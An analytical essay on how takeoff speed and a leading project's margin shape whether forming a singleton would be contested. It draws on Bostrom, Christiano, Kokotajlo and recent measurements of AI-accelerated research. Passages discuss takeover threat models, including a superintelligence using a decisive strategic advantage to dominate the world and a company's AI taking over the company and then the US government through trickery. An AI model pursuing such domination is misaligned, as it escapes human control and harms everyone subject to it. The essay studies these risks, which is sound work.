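# How takeoff speed and the size of the leader's margin affect how contested the formation of a singleton would be

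## The question and the ideas it rests on

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) thought it more likely than not that humanity will eventually form one, and that a breakthrough in artificial intelligence was one plausible route. Some people hope that a protective superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, would found a singleton and use it to keep the world safe. But armed states would have good reason to object to its founding. The usual view is that the strength of their resistance depends on how fast AI improves and how far ahead the leading project is.

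In one scenario, a company's AI system goes from roughly human level to far surpassing any team of humans at research, engineering and strategy in less than a week. The nearest competitor is a year behind. Foreign governments learn of it from the news, if at all, and by the time a cabinet meets, it may be too late to respond. In another scenario, two states advance at about the same pace over eight years. Each hires away the other's staff, steals what it can and watches the other's data centres by satellite. As the systems improve each year, both militaries have more time to consider what happens if the other side reaches that level first.

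### The terms

According to Bostrom, the agency at the top of a singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that stayed in the background and did little except enforce a few security rules. The United Nations is not a singleton because it cannot stop a great power that defies it.

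Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as technological and other advantages great enough for "complete world domination", and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adopts his definition. When Katja Grace put the idea to an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one member offered the example of Cortés and Pizarro, who each brought down an empire with a few hundred men. Others objected that much of their success was due to disease and local allies. The objection is fair as history, but the definition also covers "other advantages", and an AI could find allies too. Grace also cautioned that AI might be worth more than all human labour without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if a thousand different owners each ran their own copies.

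*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, and takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. The company in the first case takes five days to make this transition, and the two states take eight years.

A leader can be ahead in two senses. Its *lead* is the calendar time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The *capability gap* is how much more the leader can do at a given moment. Suppose the follower is twelve months behind and, for simplicity, that capability can be measured on a single scale. If capability doubles every year, the leader is twice as capable. If it doubles every month, the leader is about four thousand times as capable, with the same lead. *Diffusion*, the spread of the leader's advances through publication, trade, copying, theft or departing staff, shortens the lead.

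*Warning time* is the time between a rival recognising the danger and the leader gaining a decisive strategic advantage. *Quiet consolidation* happens when the leader secures its position before rivals can recognise the danger and respond. A singleton's formation is *contested* if rivals try to stop, slow or match the leader.

*Establishment risk* is the chance that the process of founding a singleton causes a catastrophe. Examples include a nuclear war that begins with an air strike on a data centre, and a leader losing control of its own system because it skipped safety tests in its haste. Tyranny under a singleton that has already formed is a separate risk.

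### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom made the case for a single winner in chapters 4 and 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014). Chapter 4 sorts takeoffs into three kinds by speed, as set out in the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6*. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff would leave time for politics to adapt. In a fast one, people would have little chance to deliberate, and the outcome could be settled before anyone noticed anything odd. He expected turbulence in the moderate case, with individuals and groups jockeying for position during the transition.

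His reason for doubting a slow takeoff starts from a small equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimization power to grow once AI reached human level. Success would attract money and talent, and the system would then reach the *crossover*, the point after which its own work drives most of its further improvement. After that, each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next. Recalcitrance might stay level or fall, since a project could buy more hardware or have its system read everything on the internet. With more optimization power and the same or lower recalcitrance, growth would accelerate, so he thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, though he did not rule out a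 slow one.

Grace was not persuaded. In her reconstruction, the most doubtful step comes before the crossover, when something has to speed up progress enough for the system to reach the crossover soon. A member of the group pointed out that developers would probably have used up the easy gains, such as more hardware and more reading, on the way to human level. How fast growth could be is a question for growth models.

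The labels have also been used differently since. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, in a note for the Global Priorities Project, counted a takeoff of months as fast and one of years as slow. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models racing labs with a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed, and calls 36 months "a slow case". Bostrom would have called both moderate. Claims about fast or slow takeoffs therefore mean little without a length in months.

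Chapter 5 explains how takeoff speed affects whether one project wins. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. How much such a lead matters depends on the length of the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts a week and the runner-up is six months behind, the leader finishes about 25 weeks before the runner-up starts. If it lasts thirty years, six months is only a sixtieth of that time, and the two projects go through nearly all of the takeoff together. Even when takeoffs overlap, accelerating growth can leave a project that started just behind far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. Bostrom allowed that other factors also affect the gap, including diffusion, governments that regulate or seize the winnings, and how easily a leader can stay ahead.

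Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whose dissent Grace printed with her summary, argued from the history of technology. Inventors usually sell or lease what they have, because a technology is worth more the more widely people use it, and a small group with a better method still does research more slowly than everybody else combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he found conceivable but unlikely. A state that already produces a tenth of world output would need a far smaller jump, because the figure depends heavily on where a project starts. One reader replied that a project could dominate the world by outproducing only a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies that could stop it.

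Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the current version of Bostrom's argument in policy debate the dominance doctrine. Its proponents hold that once AI systems do most AI research, any gap between the leader and the rest keeps growing, so the first actor to reach that point can turn even a small lead into an insurmountable one. They expect that actor to then build weapons that neutralise its opponents cheaply. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". On this version, the leader can start only a short time ahead, as long as the gap in capability becomes wide.

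A decisive strategic advantage does not by itself produce a singleton, because the actor holding it may not use it. The usual example is the American nuclear monopoly after 1945, although people disagree about whether it was decisive. One member of Grace's group thought the United States could have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another answered that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. The United States did not try, which a third member, drawing on Bostrom, attributed to risk aversion. On this view, a government facing an even chance of world hegemony or destruction will probably decline the bet, while an AI without that aversion might take it. Bostrom concluded that a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be more likely than a human group to use it to form a singleton.

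However, rivals cannot observe the leader's intentions, so a leader that never means to use its advantage may frighten them as much as one that does.

### Why found one, and what the founding costs

A singleton is attractive because it can solve coordination problems that independent powers may never solve. Bostrom ranked dangerous arms races among the most important of these. No single state can safely stop building a terrible weapon while its enemies continue, but an authority above all of them can make everyone stop. He also hoped that a singleton founded early, before any one group had pulled far ahead, could spread the benefits of new technology more fairly than a victorious group would.

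He also warned that if a singleton turns bad, a whole civilisation turns bad with it, and no healthier neighbour remains to invade, take in refugees or set an example. Apart from this danger of living under a singleton, he listed the danger of creating one, which he thought greatest where one nation or group tries to do so by force while its opponents still have significant power. He added that trying to prevent a singleton can have downsides and risks too.

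Establishment risk reduces the net protection that a singleton offers. In an invented example, the world faces a 20 percent chance of catastrophe this century without a singleton and a 5 percent chance once a protective singleton exists. If founding the singleton carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, the total risk is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 24 percent, which is higher than the risk without one. With these numbers, founding a singleton lowers the total risk only if the founding itself carries less than about a 16 percent risk.

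A singleton that formed without a fight would not automatically pass that test, because a fast takeoff might prevent a war and still lead to catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the sudden leap in capability most likely to produce a decisive military advantage would also make loss of control more likely, because developers would have little time to work out new methods of control.

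### How rivals could contest it

The least expensive response is theft. The Manhattan Project, America's wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, leaked key information to the Soviet Union. A rival that copied an AI system's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could close much of a gap for very little money. Sabotage aims to slow the leader down, for instance by corrupting its code or cutting the power to a data centre. Weaker parties can also form a coalition to pool their chips, money and scientists, or to refuse to supply the leader.

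Rivals threaten the leader to make it stop or share without a fight. Between nuclear powers, such threats rest on *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Whether a leader in AI could overcome that ability is a large, separate question. War can mean anything from a limited strike on chip factories to a full nuclear exchange. In a *preventive attack*, the attacker strikes now because it expects to be much weaker later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find preventive war particularly plausible when the leader cannot credibly promise not to dominate others.

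Rivals can substitute one of these responses for another, and some are much more dangerous than others. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for an American project, in which rivals keep pace if their spies can get in and may turn to military force if they can't. Good security therefore protects the project's lead but also removes espionage, the mildest way to contest it.

A singleton could also come about by agreement. Bostrom imagined widespread support building up as global problems grew more pressing, or after a catastrophe; the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put nuclear technology under an international body, but the Soviet Union, expecting to be outvoted there, refused. Some routes can combine agreement and conquest. Aschenbrenner, as quoted by Amadori and colleagues, proposes that the United States offer China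 a deal once it is clear that America will win, partly to avoid last-ditch attempts at sabotage. The notes in *Superintelligence 28* raise the possibility that, if a singleton is the default outcome, little collaboration before the transition could lead to much more afterwards, under the winner.

### Two claims

The common view about speed and lead runs two claims together.

1. If the takeoff is fast and the leader's margin is wide, the leader can consolidate quietly, because it secures its position before rivals can recognise the danger and respond.
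2. If the takeoff is slow and the race is close, rivals will contest the formation of a singleton, because they have time to see it coming and the strength to resist.

Either claim could be true without the other. The first claim is about what rivals can do, and it fails if they foresee the leap and act before it starts. It also doesn't specify whether "wide" refers to the lead in time or the gap in capability, which can differ enormously in a fast takeoff.

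The second depends on an assumption about what rivals want. In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo paraphrases a view he had heard several times, that progress will be continuous and widely shared, and coalitions will form to counterbalance whoever is in front, so nobody could gain a decisive advantage. He disputes that conclusion, but if it is right, a slow and close race may produce no singleton for anyone to contest. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slow takeoff was more likely to leave many powers in place, with something closer to the existing balance between them. A close race can even remove a motive for attack, since a rival that expects to win has less reason to gamble on war. Katzke and Futerman name this as one of only three conditions under which a state could develop superintelligence without a significant risk of great-power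 conflict, though they consider such a close race dangerous in itself.

Neither claim covers a fast race between near-equals, or a slow one in which one side is years ahead.

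## How fast capability could grow

How much time rivals would have depends first on how fast capability can grow, and most arguments for a fast takeoff start from a feedback loop. Researchers at an AI company think of ways to improve the next model, write the code, test their ideas on computer chips and train the model. If the current model can do part of that work, the next one comes sooner or is better. That next model can then do more of the work on its successor. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case, in which a machine that is better than any person at designing machines builds an even better one. He called the result an intelligence explosion.

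Companies already use AI to help build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is handing a growing share of its development work to its own AI systems. This feedback loop would be complete once an AI could design and develop its successor without people. Anthropic writes that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable.

### When growth runs away

In symbols, Bostrom's equation is

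dI/dt = O / R

where I is intelligence on some scale, O is optimization power (the effort) and R is recalcitrance (the difficulty). Past the crossover, O grows roughly in proportion to I. What happens next depends on R.

If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If R rises in proportion to I, the extra difficulty cancels out the extra effort, so intelligence grows linearly and each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

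If R falls in proportion to 1/I as the system gets smarter, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months, the third takes three months, and any number of doublings fits within two years. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line at the two-year mark, called a *vertical asymptote*, but never crosses it.

Economists usually cover all these cases with one equation, dA/dt = k × A^r, where A is capability and k is a constant. Growth is exponential when r is 1 and slower when r is less than 1. Any r above 1 produces an asymptote, though it may be far off. With r at 1.1, each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the one before, so if the first takes a year, the asymptote comes after about fifteen years.

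In recent models of AI research, the value of r comes from a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. In Jones's theory, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the output of ideas, because people duplicate each other's work. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. With a fixed human population, these two effects would rule out even exponential growth. But when A is the efficiency of AI software, raising A also lets more AI researchers run on the same chips. The exponent becomes r = 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how well extra researchers add to output and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth heads for an asymptote whenever λ is larger than β. For example, if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, r is 1.3.

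### Why the time for one round matters

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that these models make an asymptote look too easy to reach. One problem is that their equation allows nothing between exponential growth and an asymptote. Replacing A^r with A × log(A) gives a double exponential, in which the logarithm of A grows exponentially. This is faster than any exponential, but capability is still finite at every date. Few continuous equations give this intermediate kind of growth, and on its own it would matter little.

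It becomes much wider once the equation includes the time that the loop takes. A new AI model can't help build its successor until it has been trained, so capability rises in steps. The paper calls the length of a step the *generation time*. If capability grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², starting from A = 1, it reaches infinity after one unit of time. If the same rule applies in steps one unit long, capability is only 2 after the first step, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. That is still extremely fast, but capability remains finite after any finite number of steps.

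An asymptote therefore requires infinitely many rounds of improvement in a finite time, which is possible only if the length of each round shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, gave an example in 1985. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after it six months. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

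How quickly the rounds shorten matters far more than how much each one adds. If the nth round takes time 1/n, the total time grows without limit, so there is no vertical asymptote even if capability grows enormously with every round. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01, the total time is finite, so there is an asymptote even if each round adds less than the last, as long as the additions have no finite total.

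Generation times probably have a minimum. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives examples ranging from decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines, to months for a better training method, to seconds for changes to the software around a model. The quickest loops improve only a small part of the system and would soon stop producing gains. The paper therefore describes a plausible path in which growth starts as an exponential at human speed, accelerates while AI shortens generation times, settles into a much steeper exponential at machine speed, and then levels off at some limit.

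This correction to the models is valid but less reassuring than it might seem. Few if any of the modellers expected literally infinite capability. A government with three months to react gains nothing from the curve being a double exponential. As the paper points out, even a tenfold speed-up with no change in the shape of the curve would pack a decade of progress into each year.

### Three loops and who controls them

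The time for one round depends on what the AI is improving. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, separate three loops:

- In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, training data and ways of using a trained model. The main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months.
- In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. Factories then need months to adopt the new technology and many more to print a large stock of chips.
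- In the chip production loop, robots build the factories, run them and mine the raw materials. A new factory takes years.

They expect AI to automate software first, because it is entirely virtual and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows. They expect chip research to come later, partly because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at companies that don't build AI. Each feedback loop would keep running when the next one starts, which gives three kinds of intelligence explosion.

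Progress accelerates after automation only if doubling the research effort more than doubles the output. The next doubling then has more than twice the effort behind it, so it comes sooner. For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of effort, just above the threshold of one, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Their overall estimates, which they call very rough, are below. The room for growth is measured in *effective compute*, the amount of computing power multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it.

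| Loops running | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth | Who would hold power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train a model | About 50% | 10^12 times | Owners of existing chips and algorithms, mostly in the United States |
| Software and chip technology | Many months, to print chips | About 75% | 10^18 times | The same owners, with influence for chip-supplying countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
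| All three | Years, to build factories | About 90% | 10^23 times | Many countries, including China and the Gulf states |

The percentages don't account for regulation or conflict, so they apply only to a takeoff that nobody tries to stop. This omission is serious here because rivals' resistance could slow the loops down.

The fastest kind of explosion would also need the fewest partners. A company with enough chips could run the software loop inside its own data centres, and Davidson and colleagues think power could end up with one country or even one company. A project that depends on better chips needs the cooperation of foreign suppliers, who can refuse. If it also needs new factories, mines and power stations, countries that can build quickly gain an advantage, which Davidson and colleagues think may favour authoritarian states.

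The feedback loops could also arrive unevenly. Davidson and colleagues describe a "bumpy" scenario in which software rapidly improves by a factor of about a thousand and then slows, because further progress has to wait for chips and factories. A leader could make an alarmingly large leap and then advance little for years while its rivals build capacity.

Davidson and colleagues consider Bostrom's fast takeoff, which lasts minutes, hours or days, very unlikely because chips are limited and training takes months. Even with very aggressive assumptions, the takeoff model they cite gives a transition lasting months. The transition could be shorter, however. Developers can test some improvements to an already trained model within a day, and Davidson and colleagues find it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double every day or so, about a hundred times the recent pace.

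### Yudkowsky and Christiano

Equations can't settle how sharply the loop would start. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have argued about that for years.

Yudkowsky expects a sharp jump. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) draws on human evolution. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same basic design, yet only humans build cities and spacecraft. If fairly small changes to a brain produced that much ability, small changes to an AI might too. He has also compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started up in Chicago in 1942. While each splitting atom set off slightly less than one more, on average, the reaction died away. When a tiny physical change pushed that number past the threshold of one, the reaction grew exponentially.

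Christiano expects growth to be continuous and widely shared. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018) he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. World output now takes decades to double, so even this "slow" takeoff would be the fastest economic change in history. His main reason is that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, someone will build one that is a bit worse at it. That system would already be very valuable, and many companies would be competing to build and use it. By the time the better system arrived, the world would have changed, and the new system would be only modestly better than its predecessor.

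He answers the chimpanzee argument by saying that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at science or technology. The jump came when selection began to favor general intelligence, and nobody had been trying to produce it sooner. AI companies, by contrast, are constantly trying to improve useful abilities, so they should find partial versions of them before the full ones.

Yudkowsky doubts that companies and investors are very good at finding opportunities early. In a 2021 debate with Christiano, he also argued that a smooth trend in an overall measure is little help in predicting when a particular dangerous ability will appear. Regulation and slow adoption might keep AI from changing the economy much until very late, in which case world output would give no warning.

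The evidence so far favours Christiano on continuity. In scores published in September 2026 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, no new record set between the start of 2025 and June 2026 beat the previous one by more than about three points. Three points is less than three months of growth at the trend rate. The record has passed from one company to another twelve times since March 2023, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data. But AI may not have crossed Yudkowsky's threshold yet, in which case progress so far would have been smooth on his view too.

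### The pace in late 2026

Epoch's scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the best score has risen in nearly a straight line, by 14 points a year. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. The best scores among models without this ability rose by only 6 points a year.

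The feedback loop probably did not cause most of that change. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated a 90 percent acceleration to April 2024 and noted that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. People had found a better method, which can happen without AI doing much of the research.

A straight line on the index also does not prove that progress is steady by other measures. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the usual Elo rating scale, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses this example to warn that whether progress looks faster than exponential often depends on the scale.

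In November 2026 Epoch's newsletter reported a new record of 174, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The trend line for that week was at about 168, so the model arrived roughly five months ahead of trend. From June to November the record rose by more than 11 points, about twice the earlier rate. This could be the start of a steeper trend, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one model, and 174 is right at the edge of the range in which Epoch expected 90 percent of new record-holders to fall.

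Stronger evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. On Anthropic's internal version of the index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

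The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

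If the estimate is right, researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Effective compute depends on both chips and algorithms, and AI research is speeding up only the algorithms, so they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. Developing new algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes about four to nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as the work goes on, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff, reporting informally on their own work, put their speed-up at about twelve times.

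Other estimates of this conversion are very different. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold speed-up of labour would be enough to double overall progress. It disputes an earlier Anthropic estimate, which it reads as implying that the same doubling would take a speed-up of about fortyfold. The difference matters for takeoff speed because, if fivefold is enough, extra AI labour turns into progress easily and the loop is strong. If it takes fortyfold, a shortage of chips for experiments is holding research back, and AI labour alone will not speed it up much.

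Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading means doing most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, and Claude rated how far AI had automated each one, on a scale from no AI to AI working alone. AI was at least a collaborator in over 90 percent of the work, but it did none of the measured work entirely alone.

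The rise in six months is striking, even allowing for Claude grading Claude. But if Claude finished its 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that once Claude was writing more code, the time people needed to review it became the constraint. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI likewise expects overall progress to lag behind its counts of code and experiments. OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

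Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over that period. Still, we can't tell from a few measurements where a curve is going. If monthly growth rose from 10 percent to 20 and then 30, it would look like the approach to an asymptote, but growth could keep rising that way forever without reaching one. Even on Cotra's extrapolation, the takeoff would last months, not days, which puts it in Bostrom's moderate range.

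## How a head start becomes a capability gap

If two projects improve along the same curve and one starts six months after the other, it stays six months behind throughout. A takeoff that lasts months doesn't by itself lengthen that lag, but the faster the curve climbs, the larger the capability gap the lag produces.

### The same lead at different speeds

Suppose capability doubles at a fixed interval d, and the leader is ahead by a time L. The follower is now where the leader was L ago, and the leader has doubled L/d times since then, so

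capability gap = 2^(L/d)

A leader six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. A three-month lead at the faster pace therefore produces a larger capability gap (8 times) than a two-year lead at the slower pace (4 times).

While the doubling time stays the same, so does this ratio. If growth accelerates, the ratio rises even though the lead in time does not. In the simplest case with a vertical asymptote, where growth follows dA/dt = k × A², capability is inversely proportional to the time left before the asymptote. If the leader has time t left, a follower on the same curve has t + L left, so

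capability gap = (t + L) / t = 1 + L/t

A leader with a 90-day lead is twice as capable as the follower when the leader is 90 days from the asymptote, 10 times as capable at 10 days, and 91 times as capable at one day.

When growth is slower than exponential, the leader's relative advantage from a fixed head start shrinks over time. If capability rises by the same amount every year and the leader started a year before its rival, the leader is twice as capable two years after it started but only 11 percent ahead after ten.

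These numbers are only illustrations, because no real curve reaches an asymptote, nobody has a scale on which "twice as capable" means twice as likely to win a war, and two projects rarely follow exactly the same curve.

### Lags in earlier technology races

To find out how long leads usually last, Bostrom looked at earlier races for technologies of strategic importance. His examples in *Superintelligence* include these races between the United States and the Soviet Union:

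| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | July 1945 | August 1949 | About 4 years |
| Fusion bomb | November 1952 | August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite launch | January 1958 | October 1957 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | May 1961 | April 1961 | 3 weeks |
| Intercontinental missile in service | 1959 | 1960 | Up to a year |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | About 5 years |

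The lags depend partly on what counts as the same achievement. The nine-month lag for the hydrogen bomb is based on the Soviet device of August 1953, which lacked the true two-stage design of the American bomb. The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage bomb in November 1955, which would make the lag three years. The examples also come from races in which both sides were trying hard, so they may understate the lead of a project whose rivals are slow to start competing.

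### Could a lead of months be enough?

None of these leads produced a singleton. In a 2019 essay for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo argued that leads of similar length could give one project a decisive strategic advantage during an AI takeoff, even a "soft" one without sudden jumps. He assumed Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance that a single AI project could gain such an advantage above 30 percent.

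He began with history, claiming that several times in the last 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he imagined the Germany of 1939 sent back to 1910. The thought experiment leaves out supply, since the tanks would have needed more fuel than the Europe of 1910 could easily provide. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent of a 30-year lead shrinks to between 3 years and about four months.

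Kokotajlo also offered an explanation for why nobody pulled 30 years ahead during the real industrial revolution. Britain tried by law to keep its early machines to itself, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints and expertise. He argued that a whole economy leaks far more than one company does and has decades in which to do it, while an AI project would need to keep its secrets for only a few years. He didn't expect leaks and spying to speed up by nearly as much as 10 to 100 times, because they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. The project also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries to survive, since investors and parent companies already covered years of losses at AI companies.

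Kokotajlo used a small model to answer the objection that a leader would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined. In the model, each project makes discoveries and either publishes or hoards them. The leader can use its own hoard and everything public, so it works with more ideas than any other single project, even though the rest of the world discovers more in total. Having more ideas helps it find new ones faster, and its hoard grows.

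### The mistake

About a year and a half later, Kokotajlo withdrew a key step in his argument. He explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that he had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in time. He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

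In that case, every project keeps all its ideas to itself. Kokotajlo thought it more realistic that much of the leader's progress would come from public research. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas are public, it is as if most of the first car's acceleration came from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The first car still gains a little distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks sharply.

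Suppose the leader has 300 more ideas than the follower, and the follower gains 100 ideas a year. The follower is three years behind. If faster public research lets it gain 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas put it less than four months behind. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a lead of 3,000 ideas.

As a rough calculation, suppose the total stock of ideas grows exponentially, 90 percent of new ideas are public, and the follower discovers nothing privately. Once new ideas far outnumber old ones, the follower has 90 percent of the leader's ideas, so the leader is only about 11 percent ahead. Faster growth doesn't widen this gap, but it shortens the lead, from about eight weeks if the stock doubles every year to less than five days if it doubles every month.

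Kokotajlo concluded that, if the leader produces only a small share of general progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. But he still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years in a soft takeoff would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, and that leads of that length are reasonably common today.

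He also thought the conclusion would probably still hold if a single company did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. In the rough calculation above, a private share of 30 percent gives the leader a lasting edge of 43 percent, and a share of 90 percent puts it ten times ahead. The private share could rise during the takeoff if the leader's own AI systems came to do most of its research. The correction therefore matters much less for a leader whose AI systems speed up its own research than for one that relies mostly on public science.

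One reader asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo said it might, and called his own model "a bit janky". If the reader is right, two projects that share none of their ideas can become very unequal even if the leader stays the same amount of time ahead. The gap would still be limited if most research were public.

Christiano agreed with part of the original conclusion. As Kokotajlo quotes him, he thought "it wouldn't be crazy" for a major world power to pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and he expected this to happen over shorter and shorter periods if progress accelerates. He was doubtful about smaller organisations such as companies. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company gaining control of the US government through lobbying, activism and some trickery, rather than going to war with it.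 The company's own AI would probably have taken over the company first.

### What narrows a lead

A thief that steals the leader's model weights initially has the same model as the leader, if it has enough chips to run it. If the leader's capability then doubles every month and the thief can't improve what it stole, the leader will be eight times as capable as the thief after three months. A thief can keep improving the model if it also steals the training methods, or if the stolen model is good enough to do research. In a fast takeoff, a single theft of weights is therefore worth less than lasting access to the leader's methods.

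A follower can also learn from the leader's product without breaking in, through *distillation*, which means training its own model on the answers of a stronger one. This works only on models that outsiders can use, and it may transfer some abilities better than others. Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026, scored well on general tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by British and American government institutes, found it significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation.

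Publication helps the leader as well as its followers. Many Chinese developers release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, study and modify. A leading American company can build on these models without publishing anything itself.

Staff who move between companies or countries carry knowledge that no single file contains, such as which experiments failed. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), the migration of AI talent to the United States has dropped by 89 percent. Researchers who stay in their home country, or return to it, give the follower their skills.

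### What widens a lead

Computing power is the clearest example of an advantage that makes a lead grow, because projects with different amounts of it improve at different rates. Suppose two projects start level, but the one with more chips doubles its capability every six months and the other every twelve. After one year, the follower needs another year to reach the leader's current level. After two years, it needs another two. The lead grows in time as well as in capability, whereas if both projects followed the same growth curve, the leader would stay the same amount of time ahead.

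The Next Web reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The gap in usable computing power is probably smaller than this 23-to-1 ratio, because the figures exclude state money and illegal imports. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

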